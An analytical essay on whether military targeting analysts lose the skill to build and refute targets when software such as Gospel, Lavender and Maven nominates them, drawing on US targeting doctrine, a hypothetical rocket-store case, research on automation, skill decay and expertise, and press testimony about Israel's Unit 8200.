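# Do targeting analysts lose the ability to build and refute targets when machines nominate them?

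## What targeting analysts do and which skills are in question

Targeting analysts are intelligence staff who work out which people, places and things an enemy depends on, and assemble the evidence a commander needs before attacking one of them. This work, called target development, involves using intelligence to identify, locate, describe and document a possible target. Analysts once built each target from raw reporting. In some units, software now proposes the candidates and a human checks them, an arrangement called machine nomination here. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and the American Maven Smart System have drawn the most attention.

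Analysts who mostly check targets nominated by machines may lose the ability to build a target unaided, or to show that a proposed one is wrong. No public study appears to have measured targeting analysts' skill before and after such tools arrived, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence. Using that evidence requires a fairly exact definition of the skill.

### The stages of target development

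Two documents from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the work in detail. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) covers targeting as a whole, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) is an instruction on what staff must establish and record about each target. Both prescribe how the work should be done, so they are good evidence of which tasks the job contains but not of how carefully people have performed them.

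In this doctrine, a target is something that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation, or something virtual such as a website. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing the function. For a warehouse to count as a target, someone has to show that it stores weapons, and for whom, not just that it looks like a place where weapons might be.

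Analysts start with a whole target system, such as an enemy's fuel supply, and break it into components, then individual sites, then the parts of each site, such as the distillation units inside a refinery. They identify candidate targets through this study, because once they know what the enemy needs, they can ask where the enemy gets it. Any command or agency may then put a candidate forward for development. American staff call this step nomination, whether a person or a machine proposes the target.

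Next the analyst gives the candidate an identity, a location and a function. Location is usually easier, since physical features tend to be visible to the eye or a sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in the 2018 doctrine that function is "often difficult to discern", and assessing it takes a careful review of known facts and both deductive and inductive reasoning. The analyst asks what normally happens at the site, what materials it needs, and which other people or organisations it relies on. For individuals and groups, the analyst also considers culture, ideology and social norms. Answering these questions requires area knowledge, meaning knowledge of the language, places, society and organisations of the people being watched.

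The next step is corroboration. Target development is all-source work, so the analyst compares intercepted communications, imagery, human sources and open sources, and requests new collection to fill any gaps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a field in the record for intelligence gaps, described as "What We Don't Know", although a candidate target can go forward for checking with that field blank. The analyst must also choose a confidence level by hand; otherwise the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

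In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expressly decline to direct particular analytic techniques and leave those to other guidance. The standards specify what an analyst must have found out by the end, but include almost nothing on how to do so. That requires tradecraft, the learned methods of intelligence work such as weighing sources and testing rival explanations, and much of it presumably consists of practitioners' own knowledge and skill.

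The results go into an electronic target folder. At the intermediate stage, which a candidate must reach before other agencies check it, the folder holds:

- a description that distinguishes the target from its neighbours;
- a statement of exactly what it does for the enemy, and why that matters;
- an estimate of what would follow if it stopped working, how long recovery would take and how the enemy would react;
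- the parts without which it could not function;
- the sources;
- entries on possible harm to civilians nearby and on intelligence that a strike would cost.

A reviewer inside the command then decides whether the folder meets the standard or goes back to its author with comments.

The next step is vetting, which means checking whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. In the American system, agencies outside the command do this, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each agency reviews nine elements of the folder and votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. An agency that nonconcurs must give its reasons, and one with no relevant expertise or reporting should abstain. The agencies routinely have ten working days to vet a batch of about twenty candidates.

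The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction includes a sample folder that gives some idea of what a vetter can add. The target is a communications site in "Country X". The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The geospatial agency also concurs, but asks the author to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic as a "Recreation Area" and to list it among the collateral damage considerations. The author had drawn the area accurately without knowing what it was for. The example is made up, but this kind of correction is realistic.

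Vetting is optional, and in the 2018 doctrine the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because the agencies could not handle the volume. They want it for candidates that are at high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses. Clearly identifiable military units and equipment can skip it. So, at least on paper, skilled analysts concentrate on vetting ambiguous places that might not be what they seem.

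Validation is a separate check on whether striking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Operations staff and a legal adviser carry it out, and every candidate must pass it, vetted or not. A validated target goes on a list, sometimes with restrictions on the timing or method of a strike. A stored list of developed targets is generally called a target bank. Choosing weapons and aimpoints mostly happens afterwards and requires other skills.

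The same standards apply to fleeting targets, but the analyst has to work faster and may have to settle for less detail. Poor work at any speed can misidentify a target or get its function wrong. When the instruction became public, Aftergood noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) that such errors can kill civilians on a horrific scale.

### One building, twice

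In a hypothetical case, an armed group has been firing rockets from the hills above a market town. The analyst wants to find out where the group keeps its rockets before taking them up the hill, and she starts with no particular building in mind.

The group launches at short notice, so the store is probably close, and an army checkpoint on the only bridge makes the far bank of the river unlikely. She searches intercepted calls and finds one in which a man she already connects with the group's supplies tells a driver to bring "the pipes" to the old mill by Thursday. The map shows an old mill on the far bank. But she has read reporting from this town for three years and knows that residents use the name for a two-storey building with a walled yard on the near bank, where a flour mill stood before a flood. Imagery shows lorries entering the yard after dark.

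She now has a candidate, but the pipes may be for irrigation, since farmers in the valley irrigate their fields and traders there unload at night in the hot months. She asks herself what would look different if the yard belonged to an irrigation merchant. Customers would come in the mornings, and trade would peak before planting, regardless of what the armed group was doing. So she requests morning imagery and compares four months of deliveries with four months of launches. The mornings are quiet, and the deliveries cluster in the two days before each launch. A human source, who may only be repeating gossip, reports that the owner turned away a farmer who wanted to buy.

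She writes the folder and gives it a medium confidence level. In the section on gaps, she writes that she does not know who sleeps on the upper floor. At vetting, one agency concurs but notes that the shed against the north wall is a bakery. At validation, the legal adviser recommends restricting strikes to hours when the bakery is shut, and the building goes on the list with that restriction.

If software nominates the same building instead, it appears on her screen with a score of 0.87, three pieces of supporting evidence and the coordinates already worked out. A phone linked to the supplies man spent four nights there, lorries of a type seen near the launch sites have entered the yard, and someone on a call mentioned pipes and an old mill. She checks that the phone is the right man's, that the lorries are really in the images, that the coordinates match the building in the picture, and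 that the building is not on the no-strike list, the register of protected places. Everything checks out, and she approves the target.

She may well be right to. It is the same building, and the software may have found it weeks earlier than she would have, or found it when she would have missed it. But there are several things that she did the first time and has not done now:

- framing the question about supply to which this building is an answer;
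- searching the raw reporting, and so deciding what was relevant and what to discard;
- working out which place the speaker meant by "the old mill";
- thinking of the irrigation merchant;
- working out which observations would tell a merchant from a rocket store, and asking for them;
- judging how far to trust each source, and noticing that the phone and the call both lead back to one man and so are not independent;
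- setting a confidence level of her own and writing down what she did not know.

She could still do all of this in the second version. She could open the raw calls and order morning imagery, and under the 2016 instruction the targeteer, a trained specialist, is responsible for developing a target wherever the candidate came from. But she can finish the second task without doing any of it, whereas in the first version there is no folder until she has done most of it. Some of the work the software takes over is drudgery, such as copying coordinates between databases, and losing that skill matters little.

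### Building, confirming and refuting

The phrase "targeting skill" covers three different abilities. Building a target means working through a mass of reporting to find and document a candidate that nobody has proposed. Confirming a target means judging whether the evidence offered for a stated claim is accurate and supports the claim. Refuting a target means using evidence to show that the claim is wrong.

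Refuting a target means showing why the target folder's description of it is wrong. A checker who rejects half of all nominations at random will stop about half of the bad ones without refuting any. A commander who turns down a sound target because it is too close to a school has not refuted it either, since the building may be exactly what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's voting rules for vetting reflect this distinction. An agency that knows nothing about a target abstains, and one that thinks the characterisation is mistaken has to explain why.

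In a second version of the example, the building really does belong to an irrigation merchant, the supplies man is his cousin, who stays over when he is in town, and the lorries are ones that half the valley hires. Every check comes out as before, because every item in the nomination is true. To refute the nomination, the analyst has to think of an innocent explanation that it doesn't include but that fits the same facts, and have some idea where to look for evidence that favours that explanation.

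Suppose, with made-up numbers, that eight in ten rocket stores take lorries after dark, and that only one in twenty buildings across the region does. Night lorries are then sixteen times as common at a rocket store as at an ordinary building, which looks like strong evidence. But suppose also that seven in ten irrigation merchants unload at night in the hot months. Night lorries are then only slightly more common at a rocket store than at a merchant's yard, so they barely help the analyst tell the two apart. If the district has one rocket store and ten such merchants, an average of seven merchants' yards and 0.8 rocket stores will have night lorries. A site picked from among them for its night lorries therefore has a 0.8 in 7.8 chance, or roughly one in ten, of being the rocket store. In general, how strongly a fact supports a claim depends on how often the same fact turns up when the claim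 is false, so somebody has to know what else could bring lorries at night in that valley in that month.

Software could in principle account for this. A system trained on plenty of correctly labelled pipe merchants might score the yard low, and a designer could make it list the innocent explanations beside the incriminating facts. Whether any system in use does so is an empirical question. Where it does not, the checker, or whoever vets the target after her, has to supply the knowledge of the area.

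Building and refuting targets are overlapping but distinct skills. Building a target gives practice in refutation, since the analyst in the first version had to try to refute her own candidate before she could write it up. Yet an interpreter who grew up in the valley might refute the nomination in a minute ("that's Yusuf's yard, he sells drip hose") without knowing how to build a target folder. So a unit that can no longer build targets may still be able to refute them. A unit's success at confirming true nominations is also not necessarily a sign that it could catch a false one.

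### Lost skill and other causes of weak checking

A unit can end up without these abilities in at least three ways. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Our analyst built targets for six years, has checked nominations for three, and no longer thinks to ask about the mornings. Non-acquisition is the failure to gain a skill because the work no longer teaches it. A recruit who joined after the software arrived has never had to find the old mill, so he never developed the skill. Organisational loss is the loss of a skill from a unit because the people who had it leave or are not replaced. When the one analyst who knew what residents call the building takes another job, the unit loses that knowledge even though nobody in it has become less able.

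Each kind of loss would show up in different evidence. Decay should appear as a decline in the same person over time. Non-acquisition need not involve a decline in anybody, but would appear as a gap between people who trained before the software and people who trained after. Tests of individuals can miss organisational loss entirely, though it might show in staffing records or, in a system like the American one, in a rising number of abstentions from agencies that used to have a view. A unit can suffer from all three at once. A skill that one unit has lost may survive in another that still vets its work, which is a reason to ask where in the whole chain somebody can still refute a target.

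Losing these skills is different from checking a target badly. A fully skilled analyst may still approve the merchant's yard in seconds for other reasons.

One problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. The analyst knows about night unloading in the hot months and would have considered it on her own, but she sees the machine's score of 0.87 and does not check for it.

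Another is lack of time. At the routine American pace, each vetting agency has ten working days to review twenty candidates, or two a day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow expedited vetting, with answers due within 48 hours, which works out to ten a day for a batch of twenty. Commands can submit larger batches if they justify them. An analyst who would have ordered morning imagery at the slower pace may be unable to wait for it at the faster one, even though her skill has not changed.

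An analyst may also have orders to check less. Under the 2016 instruction, commanders may forgo vetting, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend against it and warn that it may significantly raise operational risk. A superior could likewise tell analysts to confirm only the coordinates and the no-strike list and leave the rest to the software. An observer watching an analyst do such a limited check could not tell whether she was following orders or had forgotten how to do a thorough one.

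These causes call for different remedies. More time or a change of orders would restore the skilled analyst's work at once. If the problem is automation bias, hiding the score until she has formed her own view might also restore it. The recruit never learned to look for a merchant, so he would still approve the yard even with the raw intercepts, a whole afternoon and a commander urging him to be careful.

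## Why checking may not preserve the ability to build

An analyst who checks a hundred nominations a week still spends the whole week on targets, so it is not obvious that she should get worse at building them. The argument that she will has four premises:

1. Checking leaves out some of the mental work that building a target requires.
2. People lose mental skills that they stop using.
3. Looking over a finished answer is too weak a form of practice to prevent that loss.
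4. The results of strikes do not show analysts where they went wrong.

If all four premises are true, analysts who mostly check will slowly lose the ability to build targets, and recruits who have only checked will not acquire it. The two versions of the rocket store case somewhat support the first premise, at least for a checker who does only what the screen prompts her to do. The other three are claims about how people learn and forget, and the evidence for them is uneven.

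### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument long predates targeting software. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made it about industrial process plants and aircraft. She argues that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the remaining tasks, usually monitoring the machinery and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than an average shift because something unusual has happened, but the operators have lost skill during months of monitoring.

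Bainbridge gives the example of an operator changing a plant's output. A practised operator reaches the new level smoothly in a few moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct himself. An expert who is out of practice may overshoot too, and then he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own control is poor. Similarly, an analyst who finds nothing wrong with a nomination might not easily tell whether it is sound or she has forgotten how to look for faults.

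Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. She says they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand and now monitored them, and that later generations would not have those skills.

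She also describes how operators can lose their picture of what the process is doing without losing any skill. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to form that picture. An analyst who has read three years of reporting from one town has a similar picture of who trades with whom and which yards are busy in August. If software does the reading, the analyst comes to each nomination without that picture, and a refresher course in tradecraft would not restore it.

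Parts of the analogy are weak. Bainbridge points out that people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors than they can, and does so faster. An analyst who has a few hours can check a nomination against the raw intercepts. Bainbridge also cites evidence that people cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour, but this applies less to analysts, because nominations arrive one by one and each requires a response. Her point about logs applies better. Managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An analyst can likewise tick boxes without thinking about what she is confirming.

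### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge was reasoning from engineering practice and a handful of studies. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is the standard source for the size of the loss. It pooled experiments in which people learned a task, went without practice and then took a second test, with 178 results remaining after the removal of 11 outliers.

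They measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. A loss of one standard deviation means roughly that the average person performs like someone who ranked 84th out of 100 at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
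| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large but do not grow steadily with time. Different rows pool different tasks, and half the results come from gaps of a week or less. In their summary, Arthur and colleagues put the loss after more than a year at 1.4. Their breakdown gives a slightly lower figure, based on three results.

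On average, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. Target development is cognitive work in which accuracy matters a great deal, so an analyst who returned to it after a long gap might produce target folders at nearly her old pace but with more mistakes. This is an extrapolation, because 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories.

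Later reviews confirm the loss but not its size. In *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results closer to ordinary working life, the average loss was only 0.38, again with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), did find a trend, with people losing half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. It covers skills with a physical component, so it is indirect evidence about intelligence analysis.

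The second premise is therefore fairly secure for people who stop completely, but our analyst still handles targets every day. Arthur and colleagues left out even studies in which people rehearsed a task in their heads. She also built targets for six years, far longer than it takes to reach a passing standard in an experiment, and practice beyond that standard generally slows forgetting. If checking exercises the right skills at all, both facts suggest that she will decline more slowly than the table implies.

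### Producing an answer and reading one

Research on memory gives one reason to doubt that checking preserves the ability to build. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better when they produce it themselves. In their first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 pairs of words. Some students read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply a synonym. Both groups said both words aloud. The students who supplied the second word later recognised more of these words and felt more confident about them.

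The advantage appeared in all five of Slamecka and Graf's experiments. In the third, they also tested memory for the first word of each pair, which all the students had read, and found no difference between the two conditions. So producing an answer did not improve memory for everything on the card, at least on a recognition test. If that carries over, an analyst who works out that "the old mill" means the walled yard on the near bank should remember it better than a colleague who reads it in a nomination. Reading the nomination as part of a demanding task would not be enough for the colleague to remember it as well.

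The effect is robust, though Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that experiments in which the same person both reads and produces words exaggerate its size. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* also reports it for arithmetic and invented vocabulary. These tasks are very different from judging whether someone described as a merchant really is one. The finding that people remember what they produce is relevant to area knowledge, which consists partly of remembered facts, but it does not show that reading other people's conclusions makes anyone worse at reasoning.

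In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) does not count recognising a correct performance, or describing one accurately, as evidence of skill, because someone may do either without being able to perform correctly themselves. By the same reasoning, a checker who can tell a good target folder from a bad one has not shown that she could write a good one.

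### Technology dominance

The theory closest to the targeting case comes from accounting. In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the "theory of technology dominance", a set of eight propositions about professionals who work with decision aids. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the propositions and tries to explain the mechanisms behind them.

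The first four propositions are that inexperienced people rely on an aid most, and that experienced people rely on it when the task is complex, when they know the system, and when it seems to reason as an expert would. The next two are that an aid raises the risk of bad decisions when it is more expert than its user, and improves decisions when it matches the user's expertise. The seventh is that continued use erodes the user's own skill, and the eighth is that a profession's knowledge grows more slowly once everyone uses such aids.

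The seventh proposition covers both losing skills and never acquiring them. Experts get worse through what Sutton and colleagues call skill layoffs, periods in which they let the system decide. These tend to lengthen under time pressure and as trust in the system grows. Novices never become expert, because expertise means knowing how the parts of a problem relate, and a system that leads them from prompt to prompt gives them little reason to work that out. A recruit may learn that night lorries, a linked phone and the word "pipes" add up to a high score. He may not learn the underlying pattern, that a store has to fill up before a launch and so its deliveries should follow the launches. If the group switches from lorries to donkeys, what he learned no longer helps him.

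Sutton and colleagues expect that novices will also misjudge their own ability, believing they know how to do a task because they finished it with the system's help. If so, a recruit's confidence is weak evidence that he could build a target alone.

Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thinner for experts than for novices, because researchers would have to follow experts for years to see a decline. Much of the research also concerns restrictive systems, which force the user through fixed steps. In one experiment they cite, Seow gave some novices a prescribed list of financial controls to assess, and gave others a similar list to which they could add strengths and weaknesses they had identified themselves. The novices with the prescribed list missed more of the weaknesses it did not mention. A nomination screen that requires three confirmations and then an approval looks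 like the prescribed list, and none of its steps prompts the analyst to consider the irrigation merchant.

### What a strike can teach

People can sometimes keep or even gain skill with little practice if they get prompt feedback. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment has to be predictable enough, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although Kahneman came from a tradition sceptical of experts and Klein from one that admires them.

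Targeting partly meets the first condition. Some patterns are stable, such as farmers irrigating at the same time each year, but an armed group may change its habits once it realises what gave it away.

The second condition is harder to meet, because an attack often doesn't reveal whether the target was what the analyst thought. The article *Battle damage assessment* lists six questions that the Joint Chiefs of Staff want answered after a strike, and none is about whether the building was a rocket store in the first place. Four cover whether the weapon had the desired effect, how far the effect extended, whether there was collateral damage to report, and whether the strike met the commander's targeting objectives. The other two cover what is required for munitions assessments and for decisions about striking again.

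Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an analyst approves 100 buildings as rocket stores, but 10 of them are merchants' yards. If 95% of strikes destroy the building, she hears of about 95 successes. She would still hear of about 95 if 40 of the buildings were merchants' yards. She hears nothing about the real rocket stores she turned down, because nobody struck them.

Sometimes a strike gives better evidence of whether the target was correctly identified. If a building held rockets, they may keep exploding long after the bomb, which irrigation equipment would not do. If launches continue at the same rate for a month, somebody may doubt that the building was a rocket store, though the group might have had a second one. The evidence is usually worse when the target is a person, because killing a man does not show whether he belonged to the group. Investigations, captured documents and local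 reporting can settle some cases, but they help the analyst only if somebody tells her the result.

Analysts who built targets by hand saw the same uninformative damage reports, so they may never have been as good at judging targets as they believed. But they got another kind of feedback while they worked. Our analyst expected a merchant's customers to come in the mornings, ordered imagery and found the yard quiet. She may never learn for certain what was in the building, but she tested a specific expectation and saw the result. A checker who orders no imagery doesn't get that feedback, and she is likely to need intuition more than the builder did because she has less time for each target.

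### The case that checking is practice

One argument that checking does preserve the ability to build is that checkers see far more targets. An analyst who builds one target a week sees about 50 a year. One who checks twenty nominations a day sees nearly 5,000, and if one in ten is wrong, she sees almost 500 false ones. The builder would need about ten years to see that many targets of any kind. This variety should teach the checker what false targets look like, including kinds she would never have seen in her own district.

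Bainbridge similarly concedes that operators whose alarms go off throughout the day get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training. If the same is true of targeting, analysts who check a mediocre tool's nominations would stay in better practice than those who check an excellent tool's.

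But the analyst learns from 500 false nominations only if she finds out that they are false. If she approves the merchant's yard and hears only that a bomb destroyed it, she has practiced making a mistake without learning that it was one. Somebody has to catch a good share of the errors and explain them to her. In the American system, the reasons agencies give when they nonconcur could serve this purpose.

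The second argument concerns time. Suppose a builder works a 40-hour week, spends 30 hours collecting and formatting material for one target, and has 10 left to weigh it. If software takes over the 30 hours and her unit still wants one target a week, she can spend four times as long testing rival explanations, and would probably become a better analyst. If her unit now wants 40 targets a week, she has one hour for each. The software's effect on her skill therefore depends heavily on how many targets a commander decides to ask for.

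In their account of technology dominance theory, Sutton and colleagues expect experts to keep developing if the aid works as an "electronic colleague" that shows its reasoning and requires the expert to contribute her own. They cite a study by Arnold and others in which such a system reduced bias among experienced insolvency professionals but increased it among novices. They also expect novices to learn more from systems that show how the parts of a problem fit together. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) noted earlier that people and computers working together may still outperform either alone. But better decisions with the aid do not show that the expert would keep her skill without it.

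Practice at one form of a task may also not help much with another, though the evidence is weak. In the studies that Arthur and colleagues pooled, people lost 0.94 standard deviations when tested in the setting where they had learned and 2.07 when tested in a different one, but the second figure comes from only four results. Still, checking a finished nomination and starting from a pile of intercepts are very different settings.

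The practice argument seems more convincing for refutation than for building. A checker who routinely asks what else could explain the evidence is practising refutation, and twenty nominations a day give her many chances to do it. But she doesn't practise framing a question about supply and searching raw reporting for a building that nobody has named. Whether a unit should mind losing that skill is a separate question. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a case study of an accounting firm that lost its own expertise, argues that organisations have to accept losing obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that the problem is losing essential ones.

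### What each theory predicts

The tool can fail in two ways. In an outage, everyone knows the tool is gone, and analysts have to build targets without it. In a silent failure, it keeps producing nominations but more of them are wrong, and analysts have to refute the wrong ones.

| | If checking erodes skill | If checking is good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | Build well at first, then slowly get worse, probably in accuracy before speed | Keep most of their building skill and get better at spotting false nominations |
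| Recruits | Confirm nominations competently, cannot build a target alone, and overrate themselves | Refute as well as veterans once they have checked enough cases, and learn to build quickly when someone asks them to |
| Outage | Output and accuracy stay low for months, except where veterans remain | Output dips, then recovers within weeks |
| Silent failure | Approvals continue at about the old rate | Rejections rise soon after the errors do |

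Under both theories, a unit of analysts who used to build targets themselves could do well in its first years with the software, so good results from that period do little to distinguish the theories. Recruits' results are more informative because recruits have no earlier skill to draw on. In an outage, how long performance stays down matters more than the drop itself, because even a fully skilled analyst would need time to rebuild her picture of the district.

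A silent failure is the hardest case to interpret because, if approvals continue at the old rate, the cause may be lost skill, lack of time or automation bias. The interpretation also depends on how often the tool was wrong before it failed. If it was almost never wrong, we would expect checkers to be poor at refuting targets under both theories, since they have had few false nominations to learn from. The theories differ only when the tool is wrong fairly often and someone tells the checkers which nominations were false.

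## Testimony from Israeli intelligence units

Most public knowledge of machine nomination in wartime comes from Israeli soldiers and officers who have described the work to journalists, usually anonymously. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives the fullest account of what happened to the analysts. It draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and on documents Dwoskin obtained. Such testimony can establish who did what, under which rules and how fast, but it is much weaker evidence of how good anyone was at the work, because nobody tested them.

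### The reorganisation of Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, which intercepts and analyses communications. Yossi Sariel took command of it in February 2021 and, with other intelligence leaders, reorganised it around data mining. In the text that the NZ Herald printed, Dwoskin says how many people made each claim about the change:

| Claim | Who told Dwoskin |
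|---|---|
| The unit cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not focus on data mining | Three people |
| By October 2023, 60 per cent of staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice as many as a decade earlier | One person |
| An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software failed to understand key slang words and phrases | Two former senior military leaders |
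| An audit found that language software was less accurate than a human officer would have been | Two people |
| Reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from software | Two former senior officials |
| The unit lost its "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could easily brief top commanders | Two former senior military leaders |

The first row is the most relevant to skill. If the three people are right, the loss was organisational, because linguists left and took their knowledge with them. But Dwoskin doesn't say how many Arabic specialists the unit cut or whether any of them worked on targets. Sariel declined to comment.

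The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret, though it looks more exact. If the technical share doubled from 30 to 60 per cent, the non-technical share fell from 70 to 40 per cent. The number of linguists need not have fallen, because a unit of 1,000 people could keep all 700 of its non-technical staff by growing to 1,750. If "twice as many" refers to the number of engineers, their share might hardly have changed in a unit that doubled in size. The decade also started well before Sariel took over. Five former military leaders told Dwoskin that the unit had already been experimenting with data science for more than seven years when he did.

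The audits tested software, so they are not direct evidence about people. According to one of Dwoskin's sources, Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the system could not tell a conversation about a bomb from one about fruit. A person who knows the speakers might be able to. So if the unit cut its Arabic specialists while the software still missed slang, it lost some of the people best placed to notice the software's mistakes. It had not lost all of them, since somebody had to know the slang to mark the software wrong.

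Sariel had set out his hopes for the technology in *The Human-Machine Team*, which he wrote during a sabbatical year at the National Defense University in Washington and published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, five people from the unit confirm that he wrote it. Dwoskin reports that Sariel concluded such technologies could replace 80 per cent of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years. In the book, he calls human staff a "bottleneck" because they cannot find or approve enough targets per day in a war, but he leaves the decision to attack to humans.

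The commander had already argued in print that software could do most of the Arabic specialists' work, which makes the claim about them more believable. But his forecast isn't evidence that he cut anything like 80 per cent of them, and it concerns linguists in general, many of whom never develop a target.

### How the target bank changed

Unit 8200 had long kept a target bank of Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, with coordinates precise enough to identify a tunnel or the floor of an apartment building. Three people told Dwoskin that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep updating the information. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

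Both of the analysts' duties exercise skill. Somebody has to judge whether two sources are independent, as our analyst did when she noticed that the phone and the call both led back to the supplies man. To refresh the target, the analyst has to check again whether the mill is still a rocket store, so she keeps practising long after she has written the folder. However, a bored analyst could change the date on an entry without checking the target.

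Human targets took longer still. +972 Magazine's sources describe a process called "incrimination", in which an officer had to cross-check evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived, how to contact him and when he was at home. The list held only a few dozen people, so staff could work on them one at a time.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, nominates buildings and other physical objects. Hundreds of algorithms search a shared store of intercepts, satellite images and social media, which the military calls "the pool", and produce coordinates of possible tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets the results, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. A former military officer told Dwoskin that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. One tool searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that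 militants used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Two people told her that the military turned to Gospel when the old target bank ran low early in the war.

Lavender, which dates from 2020, nominates people as targets. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it learns the characteristics of known militants and then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises a person's score, as does frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, and one officer says that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

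The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender differently, as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people the military may attack. The IDF says that Gospel suggests objects an analyst might focus her research on.

Under either description, the software takes over some of the search through raw reporting. But the older work could not have fully replaced Lavender. A senior officer, identified by +972 Magazine as B., says that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war and so "didn't know who the junior operatives were". Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Israeli military investigators later found the same gap and described a deliberate policy of not actively watching lower-ranking commanders and operatives.

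Analysts therefore cannot have lost the habit of developing junior targets by hand, since nobody had been doing it on any scale. When Lavender marked a junior man, the checker probably didn't have three years of reporting on him or his street. Even a highly skilled analyst would have found it hard to refute a false nomination without that knowledge. Lavender may have made the lack of knowledge more dangerous by allowing the military to target people it knew so little about, but it didn't cause the lack.

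### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

Aviv Kohavi, the military's chief of staff until early 2023, gave the best-known figures for the change in target production. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he says that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new Targeting Directorate produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. By these figures, the directorate produced targets at 730 times the earlier rate.

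Kohavi had given a far smaller ratio in November 2022, while still in office. He told a conference that the military now identified a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. That is six to twelve times the earlier rate.

The two statements can both be true if they cover different periods and places. The 2022 comparison covers several arenas and seems to describe routine output. The 2023 comparison sets an ordinary year in Gaza against an 11-day war, when staff work round the clock and an enemy firing rockets reveals more of his positions. Analysts working by hand would also have found more targets in those 11 days than in a typical fortnight. The figure of 50 may also come from a slow period, since Common Dreams reported that an unnamed source told +972 Magazine in 2023 that "there were times" when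 the military created 50 targets a year in Gaza.

It is also unclear whether both figures count finished targets. The fifty a year had presumably gone through the old process, with two independent sources and a lawyer. The hundred a day could be Gospel's suggestions or targets that an analyst had already approved. Kohavi says that the military attacked half of them, which would be about 550 targets over 11 days. According to Dwoskin, an officer from Unit 8200 later said in a talk that data science had helped to hit 450 targets in that war. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that the hundred were not raw suggestions that analysts mostly threw away. But we don't know whether each had two independent sources, or whether the half that were not attacked were wrong, out of reach or left for later.

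The figures also don't show how long each target took. Kohavi says that hundreds of officers and soldiers worked in the directorate, but he doesn't say how many people had produced the earlier 50 targets. If 300 people produced 100 targets a day, each target would take three person-days of work, which is quite a lot.

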